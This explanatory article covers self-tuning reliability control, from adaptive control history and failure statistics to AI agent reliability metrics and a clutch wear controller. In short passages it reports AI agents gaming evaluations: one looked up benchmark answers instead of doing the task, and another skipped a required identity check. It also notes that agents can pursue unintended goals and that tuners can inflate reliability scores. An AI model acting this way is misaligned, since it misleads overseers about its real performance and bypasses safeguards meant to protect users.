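# Self-tuning reliability control: can a machine be trained to operate itself more reliably?

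## What does it mean for a machine to operate itself more reliably?

In self-tuning reliability control, a machine changes its own operating settings in response to evidence about its failures. The setting may be the force on a clutch, the confidence level below which a robot hands a job to a person, or the written instructions that steer an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools). A technician who reads a fault report and turns a dial does much the same work, but a self-tuning system makes the adjustments itself while in service, often without anyone approving each one.

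### Reliability and its three requirements

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its stated job, without a defined failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. The probability is meaningless until each of those terms is specified. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists three requirements for a valid claim: a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (the "operational envelope"), and documented evidence.

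The owner of a warehouse robot that carries parcels from the shelves to a packing bench first has to define failure. A parcel on the floor surely counts, but it is less clear whether a late parcel does, or one that arrives on time by a route through an area reserved for people. Pan and colleagues argue that the definition must cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, as well as wrong outcomes. It must also specify whether giving up counts as a failure. They consider a generative AI system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person.

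A claim about reliability must also state the conditions it applies to, such as a dry floor and parcels under ten kilograms. A robot that drops one parcel in a thousand under those conditions might drop one in fifty on a wet loading ramp, and neither figure is its reliability in general. The evidence comes from tests before the robot enters service and records afterwards, and it holds only while the conditions and the robot stay materially the same. Self-tuning complicates this, because each new setting slightly changes the machine that produced the records.

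How reliable a machine appears depends on what counts as a failure. In California, companies that test self-driving cars on public roads must report every "disengagement", meaning an exit from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues use these reports as the evidence in a worked case, with public roads from December 2017 to November 2019 as the operating conditions. However, a disengagement is not a crash, and a car can behave dangerously without adding to the count if nobody takes over. A tuner that reduced disengagements might have made the car drive better, or might only have made it slower to give up control.

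Most AI developers report a simpler measure, the average share of test tasks that a system completes. This measures capability but doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of attempts, but a steady one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, while an erratic one has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt. If each agent tries every task five times, the steady one gets all five attempts right on 90% of the tasks and the erratic one on only 59% (0.9 to the fifth power). The steady agent's owner can assign the tasks it fails to people, but the erratic agent's owner doesn't know which tasks to reassign.

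In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 for this gap. They used two sets of tasks: GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, and injected faults into the tools. Over those 24 months accuracy rose substantially, but the combined reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and does not always use the same one.

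The size of that gap deserves some caution because the study covers two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and the researchers chose to weight the score's components equally. Accuracy and consistency can differ regardless of the weighting. How much this matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent succeeding on 90% of tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

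### Two loops

A self-tuning machine contains two feedback loops. In the warehouse robot, the inner loop compares the robot's position with the planned path and corrects the motors many times a second. The outer loop, or tuner, changes the inner loop's settings. It works far more slowly because it has to measure the results of each setting before replacing it.

The outer loop has five parts:

- The settings are the quantities that the tuner may change. For this robot there is one, its driving speed.
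- The feedback signal is the measurement from which the tuner works out whether a setting made failure more or less likely. Here it is the number of dropped parcels per thousand, as a camera above the route records them.
- The target defines what counts as better.
- The update rule turns the measurement into a new setting. After every 10,000 parcels, for example, the tuner might lower the speed by 0.1 metres per second if there were too many drops, and raise it by the same amount if there were very few.
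- The limits are the bounds that no update may cross, such as a lowest speed of 0.5 metres per second and a highest of 1.6.

The batch has to be large because drops are rare. At 60 to 80 parcels an hour, 10,000 parcels take five to seven days of continuous work, so this outer loop updates about once a week.

The target needs the most thought. Suppose that at 1.0 metre per second the robot carries 60 parcels an hour and drops one in a thousand, and that at 1.5 metres per second it carries 80 and drops one in two hundred. If the target is parcels delivered per hour, the faster speed is better, by 79.6 to 59.9, but the robot drops almost seven times as many parcels an hour. If the target is the fewest drops, the tuner will choose the lowest speed the limits allow, since a stationary robot drops nothing. The owner could instead put a price on each drop, in which case the slower speed is better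 once a dropped parcel costs more than about 59 deliveries. Or the owner could ask for the highest speed that keeps drops below one in a thousand. The owner has to choose among these targets, because the tuner can only find the speed that best meets the one it is given.

Update rules are often short. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe one that Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958 and that engineers came to call the MIT rule:

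dθ/dt = −k · e · (∂e/∂θ)

Here θ is the setting, e is the gap between the machine's output and a reference output, ∂e/∂θ is how much the gap changes when the setting changes, and k determines how fast the tuner adjusts θ. If the output is too high and raising θ would raise it further, the rule lowers θ. In effect, the rule moves the setting in the direction that reduces the squared error. Whitaker's group used this rule as an outer loop around an ordinary feedback controller. Annaswamy and Fradkov see the same idea in all adaptive control since.

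Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems*, built the same arrangement in software. Their test system was a prototype health monitor in which sensors on a patient send vital signs to a central processor, which can become overloaded if the sensors send too much. The inner controller computes its action from the present error and the sum of recent errors:

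u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · Σ e(j)

The weights Kp and Ki set how strongly the controller reacts to its current error and its accumulated error. An optimiser above the controller measures whether the system settled, how far it overshot its goal and how far from the goal it ended. It then searches for better weights with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and selects candidate solutions over many generations. The optimiser must run more slowly than the controller because it cannot measure overshoot until a response has finished. The tuned system was stable in all cases, with overshoot and final error both below 3%. These figures measure how closely a prototype held its goals, but they do not show that a monitor on a hospital ward would fail less often.

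### From the homeostat to autonomic computing

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a device made of four linked units of Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment, each with a magnet on top. When something disturbed the magnets, the device changed its own configuration to bring them back towards the centre. Practical work began with aircraft in the 1950s. According to Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, an autopilot had to compensate for changes in altitude, speed and flight configuration, and in 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The historical note in *Adaptive Control* (2024) credits Åström and Wittenmark with coining "self-tuning" in 1973, for regulators that estimate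 their own parameters from the data of the process they control. Full proofs that such controllers stay stable, under ideal conditions, came only at the end of that decade. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward, later took up what Matni and colleagues regard as the same objective, which is to start with some way of acting, collect data, and produce a better one. IBM brought the idea to computer administration with *autonomic computing*, a manifesto of October 2001. It argued that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage and should run themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) set out an architecture for this, in which a manager program monitors a managed element such as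 a database, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout.

### Three depths of self-change

The systems that Kephart and Chess had in mind would tune their own parameters, of which a large database may have hundreds, and install new versions of their own software. AI has added retraining, so a machine can now change itself in three ways. It can adjust a number, such as a speed or a retry limit. It can rewrite instructions or code, which for an AI agent includes the harness (the instructions, tools, memory and checks around the model). Or it can retrain the model, altering the millions or billions of internal values that produce its behaviour.

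The deeper the change, the less anyone can check in advance. The warehouse robot has twelve possible speeds, from 0.5 to 1.6 metres per second in steps of 0.1, and its makers could test every one before it enters service. A fifty-word instruction has more possible wordings than anyone could test, so checking has to wait until the tuner has produced a particular version, which a person can then read and compare with the old one. Retraining produces no such text to read, and it can alter the model's behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to change. Deeper changes are also harder to limit. Two comparisons are enough to keep a speed within bounds, but no check that simple can keep a retrained model within the behaviour its owner wants.

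To illustrate how a system can check new code, Kephart and Chess describe an accounting system that installs five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to identify which one caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module. The procedure relies on tests that can detect wrong totals and on an old version that still works.

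Pan and colleagues extend that discipline to AI systems that improve themselves. They would treat every self-made change that the system keeps as a repair. Engineers would record the exact version, test it independently, and compare failures before and after the change, and a person would confirm any consequential change. They recommend this because a retained update can damage the system's earlier abilities even while its score on the current task rises. A change of speed needs the same comparison, but engineers have far less to search through when something goes wrong.

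### Reliable and harmful

Reliability measures how dependably a machine does its stated job, while safety concerns the harm it does, whether or not the job gets done. Suppose the tuned warehouse robot now drops only one parcel in ten thousand, but it travels at 1.4 metres per second along an aisle where people walk, and every few weeks it knocks someone down. It doesn't drop its parcel in these collisions, so it is still extremely reliable by its owner's definition. Rabanser and colleagues describe an AI version of this problem, in which an agent is consistent, robust and accurate about its own confidence while it pursues goals that its user never intended. The opposite case is also common, such as a robot that hurts nobody but carries parcels poorly because it halts at every shadow.

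The owner should add "hits a person" to the list of failures, but a simple count would give a collision the same weight as a dropped parcel. Pan and colleagues therefore express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. But this product is still an average, and averages can hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for that reason, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well. They instead treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. In the warehouse, the outer loop's limits would then cover collisions, for instance by lowering the top speed wherever people walk. If the owner instead gives collisions a weight in the target, as with dropped parcels, the tuner will accept a collision in exchange for enough extra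 deliveries per hour.

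## What must the machine measure about its own failures?

A tuner can improve only what its feedback signal measures. In the warehouse, that signal is a camera's count of dropped parcels, which records the failures directly. But any machine good enough to put into service seldom fails, so a week with few drops is weak evidence that the current setting is better than the last one.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

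Suppose a machine completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1%. In *New Paper*, a summary of their research for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an AI agent working alone in a high-stakes job must succeed on 99.9% to 99.999% of attempts before its unpredictability stops mattering. Supporting the lower figure would take 3,000 clean runs, and supporting the higher one would take 300,000. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take three billion clean hours, which no programme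 of test flights could supply.

Choosing between settings takes more runs still, because the tuner has to tell two failure rates apart. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed at each setting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs per setting. Telling 10% from 5% takes only about 430, and telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000.

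The warehouse robot, which drops one parcel in a thousand at 1.0 metre per second, belongs with the last of these. The tuner needs 47,000 parcels at each speed, which takes almost 33 days at 60 parcels an hour. A weekly batch of 10,000 contains ten drops on average, but the count will vary from 4 to 17 by chance alone. A batch that size is enough to reveal a speed at which the robot drops one parcel in 200, since the camera would count about 50 drops, but it is far too small to show whether a change of 0.1 metres per second helped a little. An AI agent's tuner has the same problem with more candidates. It would need 235,000 runs to compare fifty wordings of an instruction at failure rates near 1%, and picking the best of fifty noisy scores adds another error.

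Both formulas assume that failures are independent, but failures often cluster. One wet week, for instance, can cause several. Pan and colleagues found clustering in the California disengagement reports, which hold 479 events from four companies. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. Its rate of disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variance, the researchers could not distinguish that trend from no change. Variance of that size also doubles the number of runs needed for a comparison, from 4,700 to roughly 9,500.

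### What a failure record leaves out

A count of failures means little without the exposure, the amount of use that produced them. Pan and colleagues show that the four car companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile, since a company that drives more has more chances to fail. They point out that operators of AI systems rarely publish an equivalent of miles driven, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls. Without those figures, incident reports can show how systems fail but not how often.

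The owner should also count exposure in the unit that the stated job uses. Suppose the job is stated in tasks, and an agent fails 10 tasks in 100 while making five tool calls per task, or two failures per hundred calls. If the tuner raises the retry limit and the agent now makes ten calls per task but still fails 10 tasks in 100, the failure rate per call halves even though the agent completes no more tasks.

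Some failures surface long after the settings that caused them have been replaced. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket on that advice, and the error surfaced only when the airline refused his refund request. Until then, the conversation could easily have looked like a success in the chatbot's own records. A tuner that updates weekly would by then have replaced its settings, perhaps several times, and would attribute the complaint to the wrong ones unless each record included the version that produced it. Delayed reports also make recent results look better than they are. If customers take ten days to report a broken item, last week's parcels will always look safer than last month's, so the tuner has to wait until the complaints are in or compare batches at the same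 age.

Other failures are never recorded. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, but no component appears to have failed. The tuner can still compare settings if the share of missed failures is the same at every setting, but a share that changes with the setting can mislead it. Suppose the warehouse robot drops 1.0 parcels per thousand at 1.0 metre per second and 1.5 at 1.2 metres per second, but the camera detects 90% of the drops at the lower speed and only half at the higher one because of motion blur. The recorded rates are then 0.9 and 0.75, and the tuner will choose the worse speed.

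A second, independent detector makes it possible to estimate how many failures both have missed. Suppose the camera finds 40 drops, workers at the packing bench find 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The camera caught 24 of the workers' 30, or 80%, so its 40 drops suggest a true total of about 50. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves about four that both missed. The estimate fails if the same drops are hard for both to see, as might happen when a parcel slides under a shelf.

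### Substitutes for failure

Because failures are rare and come late, tuners usually work from something that happens more often. One candidate is the near miss. Suppose a sensor in the robot's gripper detects when a parcel slips, which happens on 5% of trips. It takes about 900 parcels, or 15 hours of work, to detect a fall in slips from 5% to 2.5%, compared with 33 days to detect the corresponding fall in drops. In an AI agent, a broken rule can serve as a near miss. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but someone who guessed a reference could get in the same way.

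The machine can measure wear well before any parcel slips or falls. A gauge can read the thickness of the gripper's rubber pads after every shift, and the loss per thousand parcels shows which speeds wear them down fastest. Engineers often combine such readings into a health index, a number that runs from new to failed. Wear measurements don't predict failures with other causes, such as a misread label, and an AI agent has no comparable physical wear to measure.

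Engineers can also collect many failures quickly by provoking them instead of waiting for them. Pan and colleagues list three ways to do this: running the system through more cycles, feeding it corrupted or hostile inputs, and worsening its environment, for example with bad weather or broken tools. But a setting that works best when a fifth of the tool calls fail may not be best when hardly any do, and the more extreme the test, the less well its failure rate predicts the rate in ordinary use.

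Each of these substitutes must be frequent enough to measure at each setting, and must rise and fall with real failures when the tuner changes the setting. A correlation in old records doesn't establish the second condition, because the tuner's changes may break the correlation. Suppose the owner lets the tuner control the gripper's force as well as the speed. In the old records, with the force fixed, slips would have predicted damage well, but a harder grip prevents slips and crushes boxes. The tuner must therefore have no easy way to improve the substitute without reducing the failures. The problem is worse if the system can alter the record itself. The owner must also keep counting the real failures. At 5% slips and 0.1% drops, there are 50 slips for every drop, and if that ratio falls to 20 after some months of tuning, slips have become a poorer guide.

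### Checkers and human corrections

For software, the evaluator (the test, sensor or program that produces the feedback signal) is often an automatic checker that compares each run's result with an expected one. It is fast and inexpensive, and it returns a result for every run. But when failures are rare, the checker's errors can outnumber them. Suppose an agent fails 1% of its runs, and the checker misses a tenth of the failures and wrongly rejects 2% of the good runs. The recorded failure rate is 2.9%, most of it false alarms. If the tuner then halves the true failure rate, the recorded rate falls only to 2.4%, and detecting that change takes about 21,000 runs per setting, compared with 4,700 if the checker made no errors.

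Real checkers can be much worse than this. In τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk, another research team found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Princeton University's results page for one of OpenAI's models, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, reports 51.6% accuracy on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones. The flawed tasks also made the agent look more overconfident than it was, because it stated high confidence in correct answers that the checker rejected.

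A checker that examines only the final answer can also pass an agent that looked up the answer instead of doing the task. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard where Rabanser and colleagues publish their scores, describes an audit of their agent program for GAIA, the benchmark of web and file tasks. The agent could reach a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases it went straight to websites that host them. The audit also found false failures. The agent had failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet file because the test program lacked software needed to open it. A tuner relying on those results would have kept rewriting the agent's instructions for spreadsheets, with no effect.

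People catch failures that no programmer anticipated, and a correction often shows what the machine should have done. If a clerk changes a refund from $400 to $40, the tuner receives the right amount as well as a record of the error. A safety driver who takes over a self-driving car supplies the same kind of signal. People also intervene unnecessarily, and they miss things when they are tired or trust the machine too much. The number of corrections per thousand jobs therefore reflects the staff's attention as well as the machine's performance. An owner can separate the two by having someone review a random sample of the jobs that nobody corrected.

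### Calibrated confidence that cannot find the failures

The remaining signal is the AI agent's own estimate of how likely it is that it did a job correctly. The tuner can set a threshold below which the job goes to a person. Unlike the other signals, this one is available for each job separately and takes almost no extra resources to collect.

For a threshold to work, the stated figures have to mean something. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the jobs to which it assigns 80%. Rabanser and colleagues sort attempts into bands by stated confidence and compute

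calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of attempts in band b, N is the total number of attempts, c̄_b is the average confidence in the band and ȳ_b is the share that succeeded. They illustrate a poor score with an agent that reviews code and is right on only 55% of the bugs it reports with 90% confidence. A team that blocks every change flagged above 85% would then hold up a large number of sound ones.

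Calibration alone isn't enough, because it describes averages. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 jobs and complete 70. A states 70% confidence on every job. B states 90% on 60 jobs and completes 54 of them, then states 40% on the other 40 and completes 16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor who has time to check 40 jobs can use only B's figures to choose which ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
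|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failures found by checking the 40 least confident jobs | 12 (on average, since the choice is random) | 24 |
| Failures left among the other 60 | 18 | 6 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The Brier score is one minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so it rewards both calibration and discrimination. Any threshold sends the supervisor either all of Agent A's jobs or none of them, so no threshold can make Agent A useful.

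On τ-bench, most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were in A's position or worse. They were severely overconfident, and passing on their least confident answers helped about as much as passing on answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists a discrimination of 0.42 on the sound tasks, nominally worse than chance, although with 26 tasks a score that close to 0.5 could be luck. On GAIA, most models did modestly better than chance. The researchers asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished, because users of commercial models usually have no access to the models' internal probabilities. An operator can use that stated confidence to send a refund for review, but the agent may already have paid it.

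### Twelve measures of an AI agent

The study by Rabanser and colleagues measures an agent's confidence and nine other properties. Its first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year covers 15: six from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7). The dashboard includes no newer models.

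The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 sound ones from τ-bench. They set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where the provider allowed it. Outcomes still varied across a task's five runs, partly because rounding in a data centre's computers depends on what else they are processing. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned. GPT-4o then checked the records of each run for broken rules, so its mistakes can affect the safety scores.

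The twelve metrics fall into four groups. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores on the dashboard, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action types | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
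| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and time of a task are | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
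| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes carry higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | One minus the average severity of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

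Outcome consistency for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four succeed and one fails, and 0.04 if three succeed. Of the two agents from the previous section, which both succeed on 90% of attempts, the steady one scores 1 and the erratic one about 0.71. An error in the first version of the study gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so that version's consistency scores (30% to 75%) aren't comparable with the current ones. The old formula would have given a tuner no reason to prefer an agent that succeeds four times in five to one that succeeds three times in five.

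Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the Brier score, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. Reworded instructions reduced their performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can send an agent off on a different web search. Across repeated runs, agents took similar kinds of action but in varying order. Calibration has improved markedly in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench and has stagnated or declined on GAIA. The most accurate agent has a discrimination of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying the fifth of its work that is wrong. Newer models also break fewer rules, and the remaining violations on τ-bench mostly involve charging or refunding the wrong amount.

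Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. The top five agents' overall reliability scores are within 0.03 of one another, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 26 tasks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. An owner tuning an agent for insurance claims would therefore have to measure it on that kind of work.

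Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers optimise agents for these metrics directly, but warn that a developer could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures. For example, an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Robustness is a ratio, so a tuner can raise it by making the agent worse at the original wording of a task. The highest robustness score on the dashboard, 0.99, belongs to an agent that completes only half its tasks. The researchers designed the metrics this way to keep reliability separate from accuracy, which is sensible when comparing models, but a tuner that optimises for them needs accuracy in its target as well.

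## How can a machine make its own wear fit a planned lifetime?

A tuner that measures wear can make a part wear out at a time the owner has chosen. It runs the machine more gently when the part is wearing too fast and harder when it is wearing too slowly. A tuner that counts failures is instead meant to make them as rare as possible.

Owners want machines to control their own wear because it would make maintenance easier to plan. Running a machine until it breaks uses the full life of each part, but breakdowns come without warning and repairs are expensive. Replacing parts at fixed intervals avoids most breakdowns but wastes the life the parts had left. Staff can also monitor each part and replace it when it is nearly worn out, but then a repair crew has to be free whenever that happens. In *Closed-loop Control System for the Reliability of Intelligent Mechatronic Systems*, Meyer and Sextro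 (2014) proposed that the owner set the service date and the machine adjust its own wear to match. The two engineers, from the University of Paderborn in Germany, tried the idea on a simulated car clutch.

### Health index and remaining useful life

Two quantities describe how worn a part is. The health index compares the damage so far with the damage the part can take:

health index = 1 − (degradation so far) / (degradation the part can sustain)

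It is 1 for a new part and 0 for a failed one. The remaining useful life is how much more use the part can bear, measured in hours, parcels or clutch engagements.

Suppose the rubber pads on the warehouse robot's gripper can lose 4 mm before they fail, and have lost 1 mm. Their health index is 0.75, whatever speed the robot runs at next. If the pads lose 0.01 mm per thousand parcels at 1.0 metre per second, they have 300,000 parcels left. If they lose 0.03 mm per thousand at 1.5 metres per second, they have 100,000. The remaining useful life therefore depends on speeds the tuner has yet to choose. This is why Meyer (2016), in his dissertation *Optimization-based reliability control of mechatronic systems*, controlled the health index. The 2014 paper calls its controlled quantity "remaining useful lifetime", but computes it as one minus the total wear divided by the maximum wear, which is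 a health index by the later definition.

### The best compromises

A clutch connects a car's engine to its wheels by pressing two plates together. The plates slip until they turn at the same speed, and the friction wears them down. Engaging the clutch faster reduces wear because the plates slip for less time, but it jolts the passengers. The controller can vary how long the engagement takes and how hard the plates press at each moment.

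No single setting gives both the least wear and the most comfort. Many settings are bad choices, though, because another setting would give less wear with no more discomfort. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting reduces either wear or discomfort without increasing the other. On a graph of wear against discomfort, the Pareto optimal settings form a curve called the Pareto front.

To find the curve, Meyer and Sextro divided each engagement into 16 equal intervals. A genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, adjusted the total duration and the force at the 15 points between the intervals. A model of the clutch then simulated each candidate, and the algorithm scored it on two measures:

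wear: f₁ = ∫ (friction power)² dt

discomfort: f₂ = ∫ (acceleration)² dt

The search produced 84 compromises. Four of them show the shape of the curve:

| Compromise | Duration (s) | Wear, f₁ | Discomfort, f₂ | f₁ / f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 3.81 | 2.04 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 6.89 | 6.15 | 0.182 | 34 |
| 49 | 9.36 | 9.77 | 0.0564 | 173 |
| 84 | 9.96 | 28.3 | 0.0226 | 1,254 |

Going from compromise 84 to 49 cuts the wear measure by 65% and multiplies discomfort by 2.5. Going from compromise 40 to 1 cuts wear by only 38% and multiplies discomfort by 11. When a clutch already engages quickly, there is little wear left to remove, and each further reduction adds a lot of discomfort.

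The engineers do all this computing before the clutch enters service, so the controller only has to pick from a list. That also limits what a faulty controller can do. In his dissertation, Meyer points out that engineers can check every compromise on the list for safety in advance. The 2014 controller blended neighbouring compromises to get intermediate settings, but Meyer later advised against this because nobody has checked the blends.

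### An inner loop for behaviour and an outer loop for life

A real clutch never behaves exactly like its model, so a setting that should give a ratio f₁/f₂ of 173 may give 150. After each engagement, the inner loop calculates the actual ratio from measurements and compares it with the outer loop's target. It then corrects the setting based on the present error and the sum of past errors, as the health monitor built by Caldas and colleagues did.

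The outer loop compares the clutch's remaining life with the plan. For a clutch that must last 500 engagements, the plan is a straight line from 100% to zero:

planned remaining life after m engagements = 1 − m/500

The outer loop uses the gap between the planned and actual values to compute how much friction energy the next engagement may use. A fitted curve converts that energy into a ratio f₁/f₂, which becomes the inner loop's new target. If the plates are wearing too fast, the outer loop moves the clutch along the curve towards quicker, rougher engagements.

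### When wear doubles after 200 engagements

Meyer and Sextro tested the two loops by doubling the simulated clutch's rate of wear after 200 of its 500 planned engagements. A clutch wearing as planned has used 40% of its life by then. Each later engagement uses 0.4% instead of 0.2%, so if the settings don't change, the remaining 60% lasts 150 engagements and the clutch fails at about 350.

To reach 500, the remaining 60% has to cover 300 engagements, at 0.2% each. Wear in the model is proportional to friction energy:

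wear per engagement = p × friction energy

The fault had doubled p, so the controller had to halve the friction energy. It did so by shortening the engagement from about 9.5 to 6.9 seconds. The clutch departed slightly from the planned line at first but lasted the required 500 engagements. However, the discomfort measure rose more than sixfold, from 0.039 to 0.25.

In a second test the wear stayed normal, but after 200 engagements the researchers raised the required life to 600. The remaining 60% of its life then had to cover 400 engagements instead of 300. That allowed 0.15% per engagement, so each could use only three-quarters of the previous energy. The controller shortened the engagement to about 8.9 seconds, and discomfort rose to 0.064. Cutting the energy by a quarter multiplied discomfort by 1.6, while halving it multiplied discomfort by 6.4. If the researchers had raised the requirement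 only after 400 engagements, the last 20% of life would have had to cover 200 engagements instead of 100, and the energy per engagement would have had to halve.

These results show that the method can work if the machine behaves like the model. The researchers chose arbitrary values for the clutch's properties, and the simulated plates followed the same wear law that the controller assumed. They wrote that the method still needed to be tested in experiments, and they were building a test rig.

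### Felt pads run to failure

For those experiments, reported in the dissertation, Meyer used cheap felt polishing pads because ordinary clutch plates would have taken weeks or months to wear out. One electric motor stood in for the engine and turned one pad. A second turned the other pad at the simulated vehicle's speed, and a third pressed the pads together. Each cycle represented one acceleration from rest. Before each cycle, a position sensor measured the pads' thickness. The stated life ended when the two pads together had lost about 5 mm.

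The pads could also fail by charring if they became too hot, or by coming loose when the glue that held them to their mounts broke, which happened at random. Meyer limited the friction in each cycle to prevent charring and added superglue to keep the pads attached, which left gradual wear as the only failure for the controller to manage.

He also redesigned the outer loop. Earlier methods for extending a machine's life, including work on NASA's reusable rocket engines in the 1990s, often needed a detailed model of how parts degrade, which is hard to build. His version estimated the current wear rate from the thickness readings as it ran. It then predicted the next 13 cycles and chose the compromises that kept the health index closest to plan, with a small penalty for abrupt changes.

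Meyer ran 35 pairs of pads to failure: seven with a fixed setting, seven with only the inner loop, and 21 with both loops. The 21 fell into three series. In one, he kept the planned lifetime at 4,000 cycles throughout. In another, he raised it to 5,000 after 2,000 cycles. In the third, he stopped the rig after 2,000 cycles and cut away part of the felt to make the pads wear faster.

| Series | Cycles that 95% survive | Cycles that 50% survive | Gap |
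|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | 3,848 | 4,345 | 497 |
| Inner loop only | 3,797 | 4,204 | 407 |
| Both loops, plan of 4,000 | 3,995 | 4,047 | 52 |
| Both loops, plan raised to 5,000 | 5,004 | 5,086 | 82 |
| Both loops, felt cut away | 4,000 | 4,063 | 63 |

The gap between the two survival times measures how widely the lifetimes vary, and the full controller reduced it by about 90%. The inner loop alone made little difference, so nearly all the improvement came from comparing wear with the plan. Even the damaged pads lasted almost exactly as long as intended.

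The typical pair of pads, however, lasted about 300 cycles less than with a fixed setting. When pads wore slowly, the controller used their spare life to make engagements smoother, so unusually long lifetimes disappeared along with unusually short ones. If the lifetimes follow a normal distribution, the chance of surviving 4,000 cycles rose from about 87% to 93%, while the chance of surviving 4,300 fell from 56% to almost zero. The greater reliability over the stated period suits an owner who services every machine on schedule, but an owner who runs machines until they break would have done better with the fixed setting.

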